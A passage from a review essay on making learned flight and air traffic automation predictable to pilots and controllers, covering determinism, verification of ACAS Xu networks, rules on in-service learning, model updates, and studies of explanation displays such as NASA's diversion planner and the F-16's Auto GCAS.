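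Engineers could train a learned controller to manoeuvre legibly by adding a term to its reward for how quickly a modelled observer infers the right answer. Goyal and colleagues did something similar with the cost that their robot minimised as it moved. Training would then favour manoeuvres that are clear to the modelled observer, who may differ from a real pilot. Without a cap like β, it could also favour ever wider turns. One manoeuvre may also have several observers, and a turn that is obvious on an air traffic controller's screen may be hard to see from the cockpit ahead. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) addresses planning motion for more than one observer.

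Uncrewed aircraft have a further reason to move legibly, since nobody on board can answer a radio call and the remote pilot's reply may arrive late. The remote pilot also has to interpret the aircraft's motion. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) notes that legible motion can draw more informative feedback from people, but that its effects on the quality of that feedback remain largely unexplored. Recognising early that the aircraft has the wrong goal gives the remote pilot more time to correct it, but the pilot might also misread an exaggerated turn as an error and correct something that was right.

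Air taxis may come closest to the conditions of the robot experiments. An electric air taxi descending towards a row of landing pads resembles a robot arm reaching for one of several cups, and the ground crew need to know which pad to keep clear. At low speed, the aircraft has more freedom to line up early with one pad. But hovering drains the battery quickly, and swinging to one side would again not help an aircraft bound for a middle pad. The crew would know sooner from a light on the chosen pad, as long as the aircraft can reliably switch it on.

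## Frozen weights, deterministic behaviour and what they leave unpredictable

A drawn path or a signal light helps people only if the controller then does what they expect. Manufacturers can freeze a learned controller's weights, so that it does not change in service, and make it deterministic, so that the same input and internal state always give the same output. Both measures make the controller easier to test, but neither guarantees that a pilot can predict what it will do.

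Official documents differ on whether learned systems are deterministic. In a briefing for its research advisory committee, the FAA (2024) wrote that learned AI "creates deterministic algorithms". The EUROCAE working group drafting the industry standard describes AI as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities", unlike other avionics software. The two statements are compatible if the first is about running a network and the second is about training it. Training usually starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order, so two runs on the same data produce different networks. Once training stops, the network is ordinary arithmetic and can give the same answer every time it receives the same input.

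### Four separate properties

If a controller computes its command as u = f(x; w), freezing fixes the weights w, and determinism allows only one command u for each input x and internal state. Smoothness limits how much u changes when x changes slightly. Predictability depends on people as well as on f, unlike the other three properties. A system can have almost any combination of these four properties.

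| System | Frozen | Deterministic | Smooth | Predictable to a pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A language model that picks its words partly at random | Yes | No | No | Poorly |
| A controller that adjusts its weights after each flight by a fixed formula | No | Yes, if the weights count as internal state | Possibly | Less so as it changes |
| A network that adds a tiny random movement to each pitch command | Yes | No | Nearly | Yes |
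| A rule that goes around when the crosswind exceeds 15 knots | Yes | Yes | No, at 15 knots | Not near 15 knots |

The third system shows that predictability does not require determinism, since nobody needs to forecast pitch to a hundredth of a degree. The last one shows that freezing and determinism are not enough. Suppose the rule computes a go-around score from the crosswind c, in knots:

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.8(c − 15))).

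The score is 0.31 at 14 knots and 0.69 at 16 knots, so with a threshold of 0.5 the decision changes between those speeds. A pilot who knows the formula but knows the wind only to within 2 knots cannot always predict the decision. If the pilot's figure is 14 knots and all true values from 12 to 16 are equally likely, there is a 25% chance of a go-around. If the figure is 15 knots, the two outcomes are equally likely. Averaged over figures from 13 to 17 knots, a pilot who always picks the likelier outcome is right 75% of the time, even though the rule contains no randomness and the pilot fully understands it.

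The score is smooth and never changes by more than 0.2 per knot. Replacing 0.8 with 0.2 in the formula would make it four times gentler, but it would still cross the threshold at exactly 15 knots, so the pilot's forecasts would be no better. Showing the pilot the rule's wind measurement next to the limit, as in "Crosswind 14.2, goes around above 15", would help more. The pilot would then be uncertain only about how the wind will change.

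### What still varies after freezing

Many reinforcement-learning algorithms train a network to give each action a probability, then choose an action at random according to those probabilities, because trying different actions helps the network find better ones. Engineers can make the network always choose the most probable action in service, but they have to test that version separately because it can behave differently. If the network gives continuing an approach a probability of 55% and going around 45%, the random version goes around on almost half of such approaches and the fixed version on none.

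Memory is another source of variation. Suppose the crosswind rule uses the average crosswind over the last 30 seconds. After 20 seconds at 18 knots and 10 seconds at 12 knots, the average is 16 knots, so the aircraft goes around while the pilot's display shows 12. Designers can clear the memory at a fixed point, such as the start of each approach, and display the average. Pilots could not read a trained network's own memory in this way, so it may be better to compute averages in ordinary code and feed them to a network without memory.

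Computer arithmetic adds a smaller variation because computers round their results, which makes the order of addition matter. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Parallel processors may add in a different order each time. In the crosswind rule, this could change a decision only if the score were almost exactly 0.5. In a language model the differences can grow, because each word affects all the later ones. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab (2025) sent the same request 1,000 times to a model set to choose the most probable word and received 80 different answers. The order of additions depended on how many other requests the server was handling. When they rewrote the arithmetic so that the order no longer depended on the server's load, all 1,000 answers were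 identical. Designers can remove this variation from a flight controller, and make exact replay after an accident possible, by fixing the order of operations and the hardware or by using whole-number arithmetic.

Sensor noise usually matters far more than rounding. If the true crosswind is steady at 14.8 knots and each reading has a typical error (standard deviation) of 0.5 knots, about 34% of readings will exceed 15 knots. If the system takes two independent readings a second and goes around when any one of them exceeds 15, the chance of a go-around within 10 seconds is 99.98%. If it uses the average of those 20 readings instead, the chance falls to about 4%, but it responds more slowly to a real gust.

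Finally, the inputs may fall outside the operational design domain. A frozen network produces a command for any numbers it receives, including combinations that never occurred in training. The monitoring that EASA asks for addresses this, but it must do more than check each input's range separately, because the permitted range of one input may depend on another. The network's domain can also be narrower than that of the system around it, for instance with stricter weather limits. The aircraft could then be flying within the system's limits but in weather for which nobody has shown that the network works, and the system would have to hand over to the pilot or a conventional autopilot in good time.

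*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) sets out a process for defining the domain precisely and applies it to PYCASX, a collision-avoidance system compressed into neural networks. The resulting domain was more detailed than others defined for the same use. Software can easily monitor a detailed domain, but pilots may find it harder to remember.

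### Proofs about the ACAS Xu networks

Freezing the weights lets engineers prove statements about the network that stay true in service. The simplest proofs combine tests with a smoothness bound. If the go-around score cannot change by more than 0.2 per knot of wind, it cannot change by more than 0.1 within half a knot. When engineers test the score at every whole knot, a result below 0.4 therefore guarantees that the score stays below 0.5 until halfway to the next test point. With several inputs, a full grid needs many more tests. The simplest way to bound a network's slope is to multiply together the largest amplification in each layer, but this often gives a figure too high to be useful.

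Solvers that analyse the network's structure can do better, and researchers have tried them most often on ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for drones. Kyle Julian and colleagues at Stanford trained neural networks to reproduce the system's original tables, which took up more than 2 gigabytes. The 45 networks in Guy Katz and colleagues' *Reluplex* experiments needed less than 3 megabytes. The solver that found an error in one of these networks also checked whether small changes to the inputs could alter the advisory in a few chosen situations. It ruled this out in some of them and found changes that altered the advisory in others.

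Later solvers are much faster, and Stanley Bak and colleagues reported in 2020 that an improved method was sometimes hundreds of times faster on these networks than its first version. But most of this work examined one advisory at a time, and a series of individually reasonable advisories can still end in a collision. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe*, Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran (2022) analysed the networks together with the motion of both aircraft. They found collisions even when they assumed perfect sensors, instant obedience to every advisory, ideal manoeuvres and an intruder that flew straight.

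This is the clearest evidence that frozen, deterministic behaviour can be unsafe in ways that years of checking do not reveal. It applies to an early research prototype, and the ACAS Xu standard published in 2020 uses tables. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024), Samuel Teuber and colleagues obtained stronger results for networks that give climb and descent advisories, proving some scenarios safe for an unlimited time and listing all the regions of failure in others.

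Engineers can also use the networks only where they agree with the original tables. Mathieu Damour and colleagues (2021) proposed a hybrid ACAS Xu that keeps a small part of the tables as a safety net for situations in which the networks cannot be relied on. A proof also has to cover the arithmetic of the computer that runs the network. Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed in 2021 that some solvers ignored rounding errors, and found inputs that violated properties those solvers had supposedly proved.

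A proof about a network's behaviour makes the network more predictable to a pilot only if the pilot can use the result. For example, a pilot can use a proof that the network never goes around for crosswind alone below 13 knots. A guarantee that the network's score changes by less than 0.2 per knot is more useful to the certifier.

### Why regulators restrict learning in service

Tests and proofs apply to particular weights. If 200 aircraft each kept learning from their own flights, there would soon be 200 different controllers, none identical to the one the authority approved. A crew that changed aircraft every day could face a different go-around boundary each day. Continued training on routine approaches could also erase what a network had learned about rare ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting, and the network could learn the wrong behaviour from a faulty sensor's data.

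EASA told Halldale that its current proposal, NPA 2025-07, does not permit continuous or online learning during operations in certified environments. Engineers may retrain a model on the ground and introduce the new version through a controlled, documented change, and models are monitored in service for declining performance. The FAA's roadmap treats systems that learn in operation separately from fixed ones. According to Military Aerospace's *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*, the agency worries that learning systems may adapt in ways that degrade their performance and weaken their original safety profile.

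The industry standard, ARP6983 / ED-324, sets the same limit. SAE International and EUROCAE said in August 2025 that its first issue would cover only models that are trained by supervised learning and do not adapt in service. They say a deployed model is software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. The first ballot at SAE drew about 1,800 comments. The standard was still a draft in late 2026, and EUROCAE now lists a target of 31 December 2026, six months later than planned. A second issue is to add techniques such as reinforcement learning.

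The first issue of ED-324 also covers aircraft software only up to assurance level C, while level A is for software whose failure could be catastrophic. The approach network would probably need level A because it could fly the aircraft into the ground. It would therefore fall outside the standard even if engineers trained it on pilots' recordings. EASA's 2024 paper has the same limit for aircraft. For air traffic software, the draft standard goes a step further than EASA's paper and includes the second-highest level. The draft doesn't cover human factors, so compliance with it would not show that operators can predict a system's behaviour.

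### Adaptive control before machine learning

An old accident involving the X-15 rocket plane supports regulators' caution. The X-15 flew from thick air to the edge of space, where its control surfaces had almost no air to push against. A fixed gain, the number that converts an error into a control movement, could not suit both conditions. The third X-15 therefore carried the Honeywell MH-96 control system, which raised the gain until the surfaces began a slight, rapid oscillation and then held it near that point. The MH-96 had no trained weights, but its behaviour depended on what had happened earlier in the flight.

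On 15 November 1967, an electrical disturbance degraded the controls while Michael Adams was flying this aircraft. Adams misread an instrument, let the nose drift far off heading, and entered a spin at about Mach 5. He came out of the spin at around 118,000 feet, diving upside down, with enough height to recover. But the MH-96 had begun an oscillation that stopped it from lowering the gain as the air thickened. The pitching grew more violent until the aircraft broke up, killing Adams.

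The accident had several causes, and it is evidence against one method of adaptation more than against adaptation in general. Zachary Dydek, Anuradha Annaswamy and Eugene Lavretsky simulated the flight in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010). A controller based on later stability theory kept the simulated aircraft under control where a reconstruction of the older design lost control.

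The case for adaptation is strongest after an aircraft is damaged. In 1989, an engine failure on United Airlines flight 232, a DC-10, knocked out all hydraulic power. The crew steered with the thrust of the two remaining engines, and 184 of the 296 people on board survived the crash landing. A controller tuned to an intact aircraft would have behaved consistently but wrongly. Engineers also cannot list every kind of damage in advance.

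NASA flew a modified F-15 whose neural network adjusted itself in flight. John Bosworth and Peggy Williams-Hayes (2007) reported trials in which engineers simulated a jammed stabilator, one of the moving tail surfaces, while pilots flew in formation. Adaptation generally improved the response in pitch, but in roll pilots tended to get into oscillations in which each correction overshot and led to another. Pilots learn how a damaged aircraft responds by trying the controls, which is harder while the response is changing.

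Engineers can limit which parts of a learned controller adapt during flight. For *Neural-Fly* (2022), Michael O'Connell, Guanya Shi and colleagues at Caltech trained a network on 12 minutes of drone flight data and then froze it. Only a small set of coefficients that multiply the network's outputs kept adjusting to the wind. A certifier could set bounds on those coefficients and test the controller at the extremes.

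A network can adapt without any change to its weights. Ashish Kumar and colleagues (2021) trained two networks in simulation to control a four-legged robot. One makes the robot walk, and the other estimates from recent movements how the ground or the load has changed. Both are frozen in use, yet the robot adjusts within fractions of a second. A rule that bans changes to the weights would allow this kind of adaptation, although it could affect a pilot in much the same way as learning in flight. It would be more useful for regulators to ask how far the response to the same instrument readings can change during a flight, whether through weights, gains or memory.

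### When a better version is harder to predict

The weights stay frozen only until the next update. Suppose engineers test an old and a new version of the approach network on 1,000 approaches (the numbers are invented). The old version makes the right decision on 960 and the new one on 980. The new version fixes 35 of the 40 old errors but introduces 15 new ones. Three-quarters of its 20 errors are therefore in situations that the old version handled correctly and where crews have learned to trust the network.

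Gagan Bansal, Besmira Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied this problem in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*. They measured an update's compatibility as the share of cases the old version got right that the new one also gets right. In the example, it is 945/960, or 98.4%. They then ran an experiment with Marvin, the AI adviser whose errors online workers had to learn. Partway through, they replaced Marvin with a more accurate version. The workers did better when they already knew about the remaining errors, but worse than with no update when the errors were in new places.

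Ordinary retraining did not produce compatible updates on real data about criminal reoffending, deaths in hospital and credit risk. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues therefore added a penalty during training:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × (loss on cases the old version got right).

A larger λ discourages new errors but can leave more of the old ones uncorrected. They found that engineers could make updates more compatible while keeping much of the gain in accuracy.

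This measure counts only right and wrong decisions, so for flight automation it misses updates that change the network's behaviour without making it less correct. Suppose an update lowers the network's threshold speed for going around at 300 feet from 145 knots to 140, and that either choice is safe. If the airspeeds on marginal approaches are spread evenly from 135 to 155 knots, the decision changes on a quarter of them, and a pilot who used to forecast all of them correctly would now be right on only 75%. Engineers should therefore also measure how often the two versions act differently, and run the forecasting test on crews who know only the old version.

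EASA recognised in its September 2026 conference paper that AI systems may be sensitive to model updates, and its 2024 guidance calls for strict version control so that only tested and approved models enter service. Under the same guidance, applicants should identify the new skills users will need by comparing the system with how the work was done before, then provide theory, practice and on-the-job mentoring. The guidance sets no threshold for how large a change in behaviour should require new training. Airlines could use the scale they already have for training on the differences between aircraft variants. The FAA grades this training from level A, which can be a handout, to level E, which requires a full simulator or the aircraft itself.

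An update could trigger training according to what the comparison finds. The thresholds would be for regulators to set.

| Difference between the versions | Reasonable response |
|---|---|
| Same decisions throughout the domain, slightly different commands | Repeat the safety tests and notify crews |
| The go-around boundary moves but stays simple to describe | Issue a bulletin and have crews practise forecasting near the new boundary |
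| New errors where crews had come to rely on the network | Change the update, or require simulator training before release |

The 737 MAX shows how commercial pressure can work against the last response. The FAA originally accepted Level B computer-based training for pilots moving from the previous 737, which saved airlines the cost of simulator sessions. A manufacturer that retrained its network every month would have a similar reason to describe each change as minor.

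Fewer, larger updates would give crews more time with each version but leave known errors in service for longer. An urgent correction should not wait for a training cycle. The manufacturer could first restrict the network to conditions where the old version is reliable, a restriction crews can learn from a short notice, and then release the new version once they have practised with it. An airline would also need to avoid a long changeover in which pilots fly both versions on the same day, or at least show the version clearly in the cockpit.

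## Explanation displays for pilots

Even a controller that never changes in service can surprise its crew, so a manufacturer may want to show pilots why the controller acts as it does. Researchers have mostly tested such displays on diversions, where pilots have minutes to compare airports. The best-known example of automation that acts when only seconds remain is a fighter's ground-collision avoidance system, which takes control without displaying an explanation.

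### NASA's emergency planner

NASA's Emergency Landing Planner recommends where to land when a flight cannot continue as planned. It estimates the risks of flying to each runway, approaching it and landing, then ranks the options. In an early simulator trial, many pilots preferred long runways to shorter ones with better weather and wind. Pilots who chose a long runway that was a poor option overall tended to crash, which suggested that they had not recognized how risky it was.

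*An Experimental Study of the Effect of Transparency on Pilot Trust* (Ho, Koltai and Johnson, 2014) tested whether showing the planner's assessment would help. Twelve commercial pilots worked through six diversions around Denver on presentation slides, with no time limit. They ranked the options, which appeared in random order. The basic version gave the weather, runway details and a map of the route. Another version added the chance of landing at the first attempt, such as 34%. The fullest version also gave a reason for each stage of the flight, such as a crosswind too high for a safe landing.

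Pilots trusted the planner significantly more when they saw its reasons than when they saw only the basic information, and all 12 preferred the fullest version. They rated their workload lowest with the percentage alone, but the difference was not significant. Ho and colleagues suspected that some pilots had relied on the percentage and looked less closely at everything else.

In half of the study's scenarios, the planner's recommendations were poor because the planner lacked a relevant fact that the pilots knew, such as a passenger's medical emergency. The table shows how closely the pilots' rankings matched the planner's, and how closely they matched a pooled ranking from all 12 pilots. A correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relationship.

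| Comparison | Basic information | Percentage added | Percentage and reasons added |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the planner, when it had all the facts | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| With the planner, when it lacked a fact | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.42 |
| With the pooled ranking, when the planner lacked a fact | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.48 |

When the planner lacked a fact, pilots who saw its reasons ranked the options more like the planner and less like their colleagues. This is consistent with over-trust, a possibility Ho and colleagues raised. The planner's explanation could be faithful to its reasoning and still mislead pilots, because a sound account of the runway and crosswind leaves out the hospital. Pilots were about as confident in these scenarios as in the others.

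The evidence is weak, however. None of these differences between the display versions was statistically significant, and the pooled ranking includes each pilot's own answers, so it is not an independent standard.

### Less checking, with six aircraft to divert

A later NASA tool, the Autonomous Constrained Flight Planner, uses the same method to help someone on the ground who looks after several flights. In *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*, Sadler, Battiste and colleagues put 12 airline pilots in this role under time pressure. Each pilot had to divert six aircraft in each of six scenarios, with the same three levels of explanation as before. The pilots could always open the weather reports and approach charts behind a recommendation, so the researchers could count how often they did.

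Pilots checked 62–65% of recommendations when shown basic information, and significantly fewer, 28–44%, when shown the percentage, with or without reasons. Whether they also looked at other airports depended on the risk. For low-risk aircraft, the recommended diversion had at least an 80% chance of a successful first landing, while for high-risk aircraft the best available chance was 40–65%.

| Pilots looked at other options | Basic information | Percentage added | Percentage and reasons added |
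|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk aircraft | 74% | 38% | 37% |
| High-risk aircraft | 73% | 76% | 78% |

Trust was again highest when pilots saw the reasons. Sadler and colleagues state in their abstract that agreement with the planner also rose, but their analysis found no significant effect of explanation on agreement. Pilots accepted between 73% and 95% of recommendations, depending on the condition.

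Almost all of the change in pilots' checking came when the percentage was added. Adding reasons made no significant further difference, so the reasons seem to have affected what pilots said about the planner more than how they used it. One pilot later suggested that the planner use a different decision method, but described essentially the one it already used.

Whether pilots benefit from checking less depends on how often the planner is wrong. In this study, the planner always recommended the best option by its own calculation, so the study could not show whether pilots would miss a bad recommendation. Pilots who skipped a check had more time for the other five aircraft, and they kept looking for alternatives when the displayed risk was high, which seems a sensible way to divide their attention.

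But suppose that one low-risk recommendation in 100 were wrong, that a check always revealed the error, and that pilots checked wrong recommendations as often as right ones. If pilots checked 63% of recommendations, they would miss 0.37 errors per 100 recommendations. If they checked 31%, roughly the rate for low-risk aircraft with the percentage on display, they would miss 0.69. The most dangerous error would be a bad diversion with a reassuring percentage, because pilots would be least likely to check it.

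Asking pilots to check every AI recommendation is unrealistic. *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (Zhang and Reicherts, 2025) reviews its authors' own studies. In one, pilots said they would not trust an AI blindly, but they also rejected reviewing every recommendation. In another, people over-relied on an AI's advice more often as they gained experience with it, even when the sessions were short and spread out. A single-session laboratory study may therefore underestimate over-reliance.

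### Helping pilots make their own plan

A decision aid can also support pilots' own reasoning before anyone needs a recommendation. Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, tested this idea with 32 professional pilots, who flew a desktop Airbus A320 simulator with a tablet beside them. Eight pilots used each of four versions of a diversion tool:

- A plain table of nearby airports, available once an emergency began.
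- The table with up to three recommended airports, and yellow and red highlights showing which criteria an airport barely met or failed.
- The highlights without recommendations, available throughout the flight so that pilots could prepare.
- The highlights throughout the flight, with recommendations added in an emergency.

The recommendations came from a hand-tuned scoring formula rather than machine learning, but the formula had too many parts for pilots to follow easily.

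In one scenario, Hamburg airport closed about an hour before landing. The tool favoured Hanover, the usual alternative, but did not account for the many other Hamburg-bound flights that would also divert there. The researchers had told pilots beforehand that the AI ignored anything missing from the table. Even so, six of the eight pilots who saw only recommendations chose Hanover without thinking about traffic, compared with one of eight with the plain table, four of eight with only highlights and three of eight with both highlights and recommendations. Only the difference between recommendations alone and the plain table was statistically significant, and with groups this small the size of the effect is very uncertain.

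Knowing a fact about the system's inputs did not reliably protect pilots once they saw a recommendation. The highlights did not protect them either, and sometimes made matters worse. For example, the highlights marked slightly damp runways at several airports, including Berlin, in red, which was accurate but made a minor point look important. Pilots with the plain table dismissed the dampness as harmless or did not mention it. Many of those with highlights agreed that it was harmless but still found the red hard to ignore, and some began to favour Hanover.

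The tool saved time in some emergencies. After an engine failure, pilots with highlights alone decided 99 seconds faster on average than those with the plain table, and pilots with both features decided 119 seconds faster. In a scenario where a passenger had a heart attack over the sea between Tenerife and mainland Europe, pilots with both features were 82 seconds faster than those with recommendations alone, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). Many had already planned to use Casablanca, the nearest airport, in an urgent emergency. The recommendation confirmed their plan, whereas pilots who had only the recommendation had to check it from the beginning. This fits the argument that an operator's existing expectation makes a quick check possible.

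The pilots wanted a different kind of explanation from the one most researchers study. Seventeen of the 32 asked what the tool's figures included, such as whether the time to an airport covered the approach. Only three asked why the tool recommended a particular airport, and four asked how it weighted the criteria. Thirty said the tool's greatest benefit was gathering the information in one place. Pilots in Zhang and colleagues' earlier interviews also worried less about transparency than about an assistant that could not handle a complicated situation and added to their work.

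### What it is doing, why, and what comes next

In 2014, Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed a model called situation-awareness-based agent transparency, which divides the information a display can give into three levels. Level 1 is what the system is doing or proposing, level 2 is its reasoning, and level 3 is a projection of what will happen next. These levels closely match Earl Wiener's three questions.

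Under the model, operators may not always need all three. According to Sadler and colleagues' summary, someone short of time may need only the proposed action and the projected outcome, and showing the reasoning could do harm by delaying the decision. The best-known model of transparency therefore allows the reasons to be left out in much the same circumstances as EASA's guidance does.

Experiments usually add the levels in order. In the experiment by Mercado and colleagues on accepting an agent's advice, people managing several uncrewed vehicles performed better as each level was added, without a rise in workload or response time. This is good evidence for full displays when people have time to evaluate a plan, but it doesn't establish how much projections would help by themselves, because people who saw them also saw the reasons.

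NASA's planner studies added the levels in a different order. Sadler and colleagues class the percentage as projection and the statements about each stage as reasoning, so their pilots received projection first. Pilots checked less when the percentage was added, and adding the reasons barely changed how much they checked. This suggests that projection has more influence on what busy operators do. But the percentage was a forecast of a landing's outcome, and nobody asked the pilots to forecast the planner's next recommendation, so the result is little evidence about predictability itself. A better test would give one group only projections and another only reasons, then measure how well each group forecasts the planner's recommendations.

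Explanations can also help people reject bad advice. Julia Wright and colleagues (2016) had people supervise a convoy with an agent whose route suggestions were sometimes wrong. People who could see the agent's reasoning accepted fewer wrong suggestions than those who could not. When the researchers added ambiguous information, people became complacent again. The benefit thus depended on whether people could check the reasoning against the situation.

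### What a display costs

An explanation takes time to read and judge, and it usually makes pilots look away from something else. Designers can reduce both problems by putting the information where pilots already look, but the evidence is mixed on how large these problems are.

Koen van de Merwe, Steven Mallam and Salman Nazir (2024) reviewed 17 controlled experiments on transparency in safety-critical work. Transparency tended to improve situation awareness and performance without adding to workload when people supervised a system or responded to its proposals. Results varied with the task, the type of system and how well designers had integrated the information into the main display. The review is reasonable evidence against the claim that explanations always overload operators, but it does not establish that a pilot could use an explanation in the last seconds of an approach.

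Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, reached a less favourable conclusion. They had 24 US Army aviators perform four cockpit-like tasks at once on a desktop simulator: watching warning lights, answering radio calls, tracking a target and managing fuel. Automation took over a task when the aviator's estimated workload was too high and returned it when workload was low. In some sessions, an extra panel showed the workload estimate and the thresholds for switching. In some sessions, the aviator decided whether to make each switch, and in others the system switched automatically.

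The researchers concluded that the panel increased workload and made pilots worse at anticipating events, and they advised hiding it by default. But their averages suggest the opposite on several measures. The table averages the sessions with voluntary and automatic switching.

| Measure | Without the panel | With the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Score on questions about what would happen next (0 to 1) | 0.29 | 0.63 |
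| Score on questions about what was going on (0 to 1) | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Multitasking efficiency (higher is better) | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Workload as rated by aviators (0 to 100) | 61.4 | 61.0 |
| Rate of looking back at the tracking task | 3.6 | 2.9 |

The most likely explanation is that the researchers misread the direction of their combined scores, which merged ten measures for workload and ten for situation awareness. The table of averages could also contain an error. Until someone resolves the conflict, the advice to hide the panel has little support. If the averages are right, the panel helped pilots anticipate events but made them less aware of the current situation.

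The gaze data directly measure one drawback of the panel. When it was on the screen, pilots looked back at the tracking task about 19% less often. Their tracking scores did not get worse, but a pilot who looks away from the airspeed for longer may have less margin for error than someone following a moving circle.

Aviators also scored higher on questions about the current situation when they switched control themselves (0.84) than when it switched automatically (0.64). One of the questions was which tasks had recently been automated, and people naturally remember a change they made. A pilot who approves an action expects it without needing an extra display. But approval takes time, and an unconscious or distracted pilot cannot give it.

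*The Transparency Paradox in Explainable AI* adds little to this evidence, although its title suggests that too much explanation is a proven hazard. Margondai and Mouloua chose their model's constants so that performance would rise and then fall as information increased, so the simulated curve only reproduces their assumption. The results table also doesn't match the model's formula. With no information, the formula predicts that a user's average sense of control will grow from 1 to e^(0.1 × 10) = 2.72 over a session, but the table gives 1.27. Margondai and Mouloua say that tests with people are under way, and those will be more useful than the simulation.

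### Auto GCAS, which acts first

The US Air Force began fitting its F-16 fighters with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) in 2014. The system continually simulates a recovery from the aircraft's current position and compares the simulated path with a digital map of the terrain. When that path would only just clear the ground, the system takes control, rolls the wings level and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity. It then returns control to the pilot.

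The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) does not give a reason before it acts, and often the pilot could not use one. In 2016, a trainee over Arizona lost consciousness in a hard turn, and his F-16 dived towards the ground while his instructor radioed him to recover. Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft out of the dive. Other pilots may be conscious but absorbed in a target or disoriented in cloud, and they might have time to notice a warning but not to evaluate an explanation.

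Giving an explanation before the manoeuvre would require the system to act earlier. An F-16 diving at 30 degrees and 400 knots loses about 340 feet per second. Once a 5 g pull-up is under way, it needs roughly 470 feet to level off. Giving the pilot three seconds to read a reason would take another 1,000 feet, so the explanation would have to appear at about three times the height. Fighter pilots often dive towards the ground on purpose, and many of these early explanations would interrupt dives they were about to end anyway.

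Engineers call an unneeded automatic intervention a nuisance activation. Suppose, using invented rates, that a pilot needs a rescue once in 50,000 flying hours and the system also intervenes unnecessarily once in 500 hours. The system would produce 100 nuisance activations for every rescue. Pilots would learn to expect it to be wrong, and might switch it off.

Pilots fiercely resisted Auto GCAS during its long development, according to *Distrust of Automation* (2021), slides published by the Australian Society of Air Safety Investigators. The slides give a 2017 figure of four confirmed saves. Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, has since reported more than ten pilots saved.

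Pilots came to trust the system mostly because of how it behaved. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, a case study of test pilots by Lyons, Ho and colleagues, found that trust depended on avoiding nuisance activations, on recovery manoeuvres that resembled what a pilot would do, and on training that demonstrated the system's reliability. Each of these helps a pilot know when the system will act or what it will do, and none requires the system to give a reason. Niedober, Cacanindin and colleagues (2014) studied the engineers and credited the pilots' trust to the close fit between the two groups' cultures. They concluded that the way the engineers designed and tested the system had encouraged pilots to trust it about as much as its abilities deserved.

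On the F-16, two chevrons on the head-up display, the transparent screen in front of the windscreen, show pilots when a recovery is approaching. The chevrons move towards each other, and the manoeuvre begins when they meet. In Chen's model, this is projection without reasoning. Pilots can read the display without looking away from the view ahead, and can avoid the recovery by pulling up first.

Forecasts can also have side effects. Nhut Ho and colleagues (2017) interviewed operational F-16 pilots during the first year of a field study and found that they generally trusted the system, with healthy scepticism. Unexpectedly, they also found that the chevrons might change how pilots flew. For example, a pilot could use them to judge how much lower to go, using a last defence as a routine guide. Designers therefore need to test whether pilots understand a forecast and watch how they use it over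 months of flying.

Auto GCAS shows that pilots can come to trust automation that takes control without giving a reason. By contrast, one of the pilots Zhang and colleagues interviewed, most of whom were former fighter pilots, wanted to be involved before his aircraft did anything automatically. The evidence on Auto GCAS comes from interviews and case studies, however, and nobody compared the system with a version that gave reasons. Auto GCAS also follows written rules and has a single purpose, which every pilot shares. It intervenes so rarely and so late that the reason is usually obvious afterwards.

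The approach network would be harder to accept on the same terms because it controls every approach, and a go-around at 300 feet may have several plausible causes. The chevrons could still be a useful model. A marker that moved towards a limit as the go-around score approached its threshold would warn the crew at a glance, and they could prepare to climb away before the network acted. In gusty wind, however, the marker might jump back and forth too quickly to be useful, so engineers would first have to check how steady the score is.

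## Explanation displays for air traffic controllers

A pilot supervises one aircraft, while an en-route air traffic controller is responsible for every aircraft in a sector. The controller must keep each pair at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically, and pass each aircraft to the next sector at an agreed place and height. This requires planning several minutes ahead. A turn that resolves one conflict can create another with a third aircraft ten minutes later, so an explanation that covers only the first two aircraft omits part of what the controller has to judge.

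A software agent can propose clearances, which are instructions to turn, climb, descend or change speed, or it can issue them itself. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) outlines an agent called Mallard that would issue them. Every few seconds it would simulate the sector's traffic up to an hour ahead, with variations in wind, slow pilot responses and 15 minutes of lost radio contact, and it would act only on a plan that kept all the aircraft apart. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* describes a hypothetical trial in London's en-route airspace in which a trained network only recommends clearances. The controller speaks to the pilots and remains responsible for every instruction, and so needs advice that is easy to say in standard radio phrases and possible to defend afterwards.

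Many algorithms produce advice that fails this test. According to Kent and colleagues, mathematically optimal solutions often look erratic to controllers, and agents trained by reinforcement learning tend to issue streams of tiny heading changes. Mallard instead chooses from a ranked list of manoeuvres that controllers already use. It has so far been evaluated only through walkthroughs with UK controllers and tests on simplified traffic, so nobody knows how well controllers would anticipate its choices.

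### Watching Hawk and Falcon

Mallard comes from Project Bluebird, a partnership between the UK air traffic provider NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter. *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which controllers watched two of the project's other agents manage a simulated sector and thought aloud about what they saw. The paper does not state how many controllers took part, so its findings describe their responses but do not measure how common each response was.

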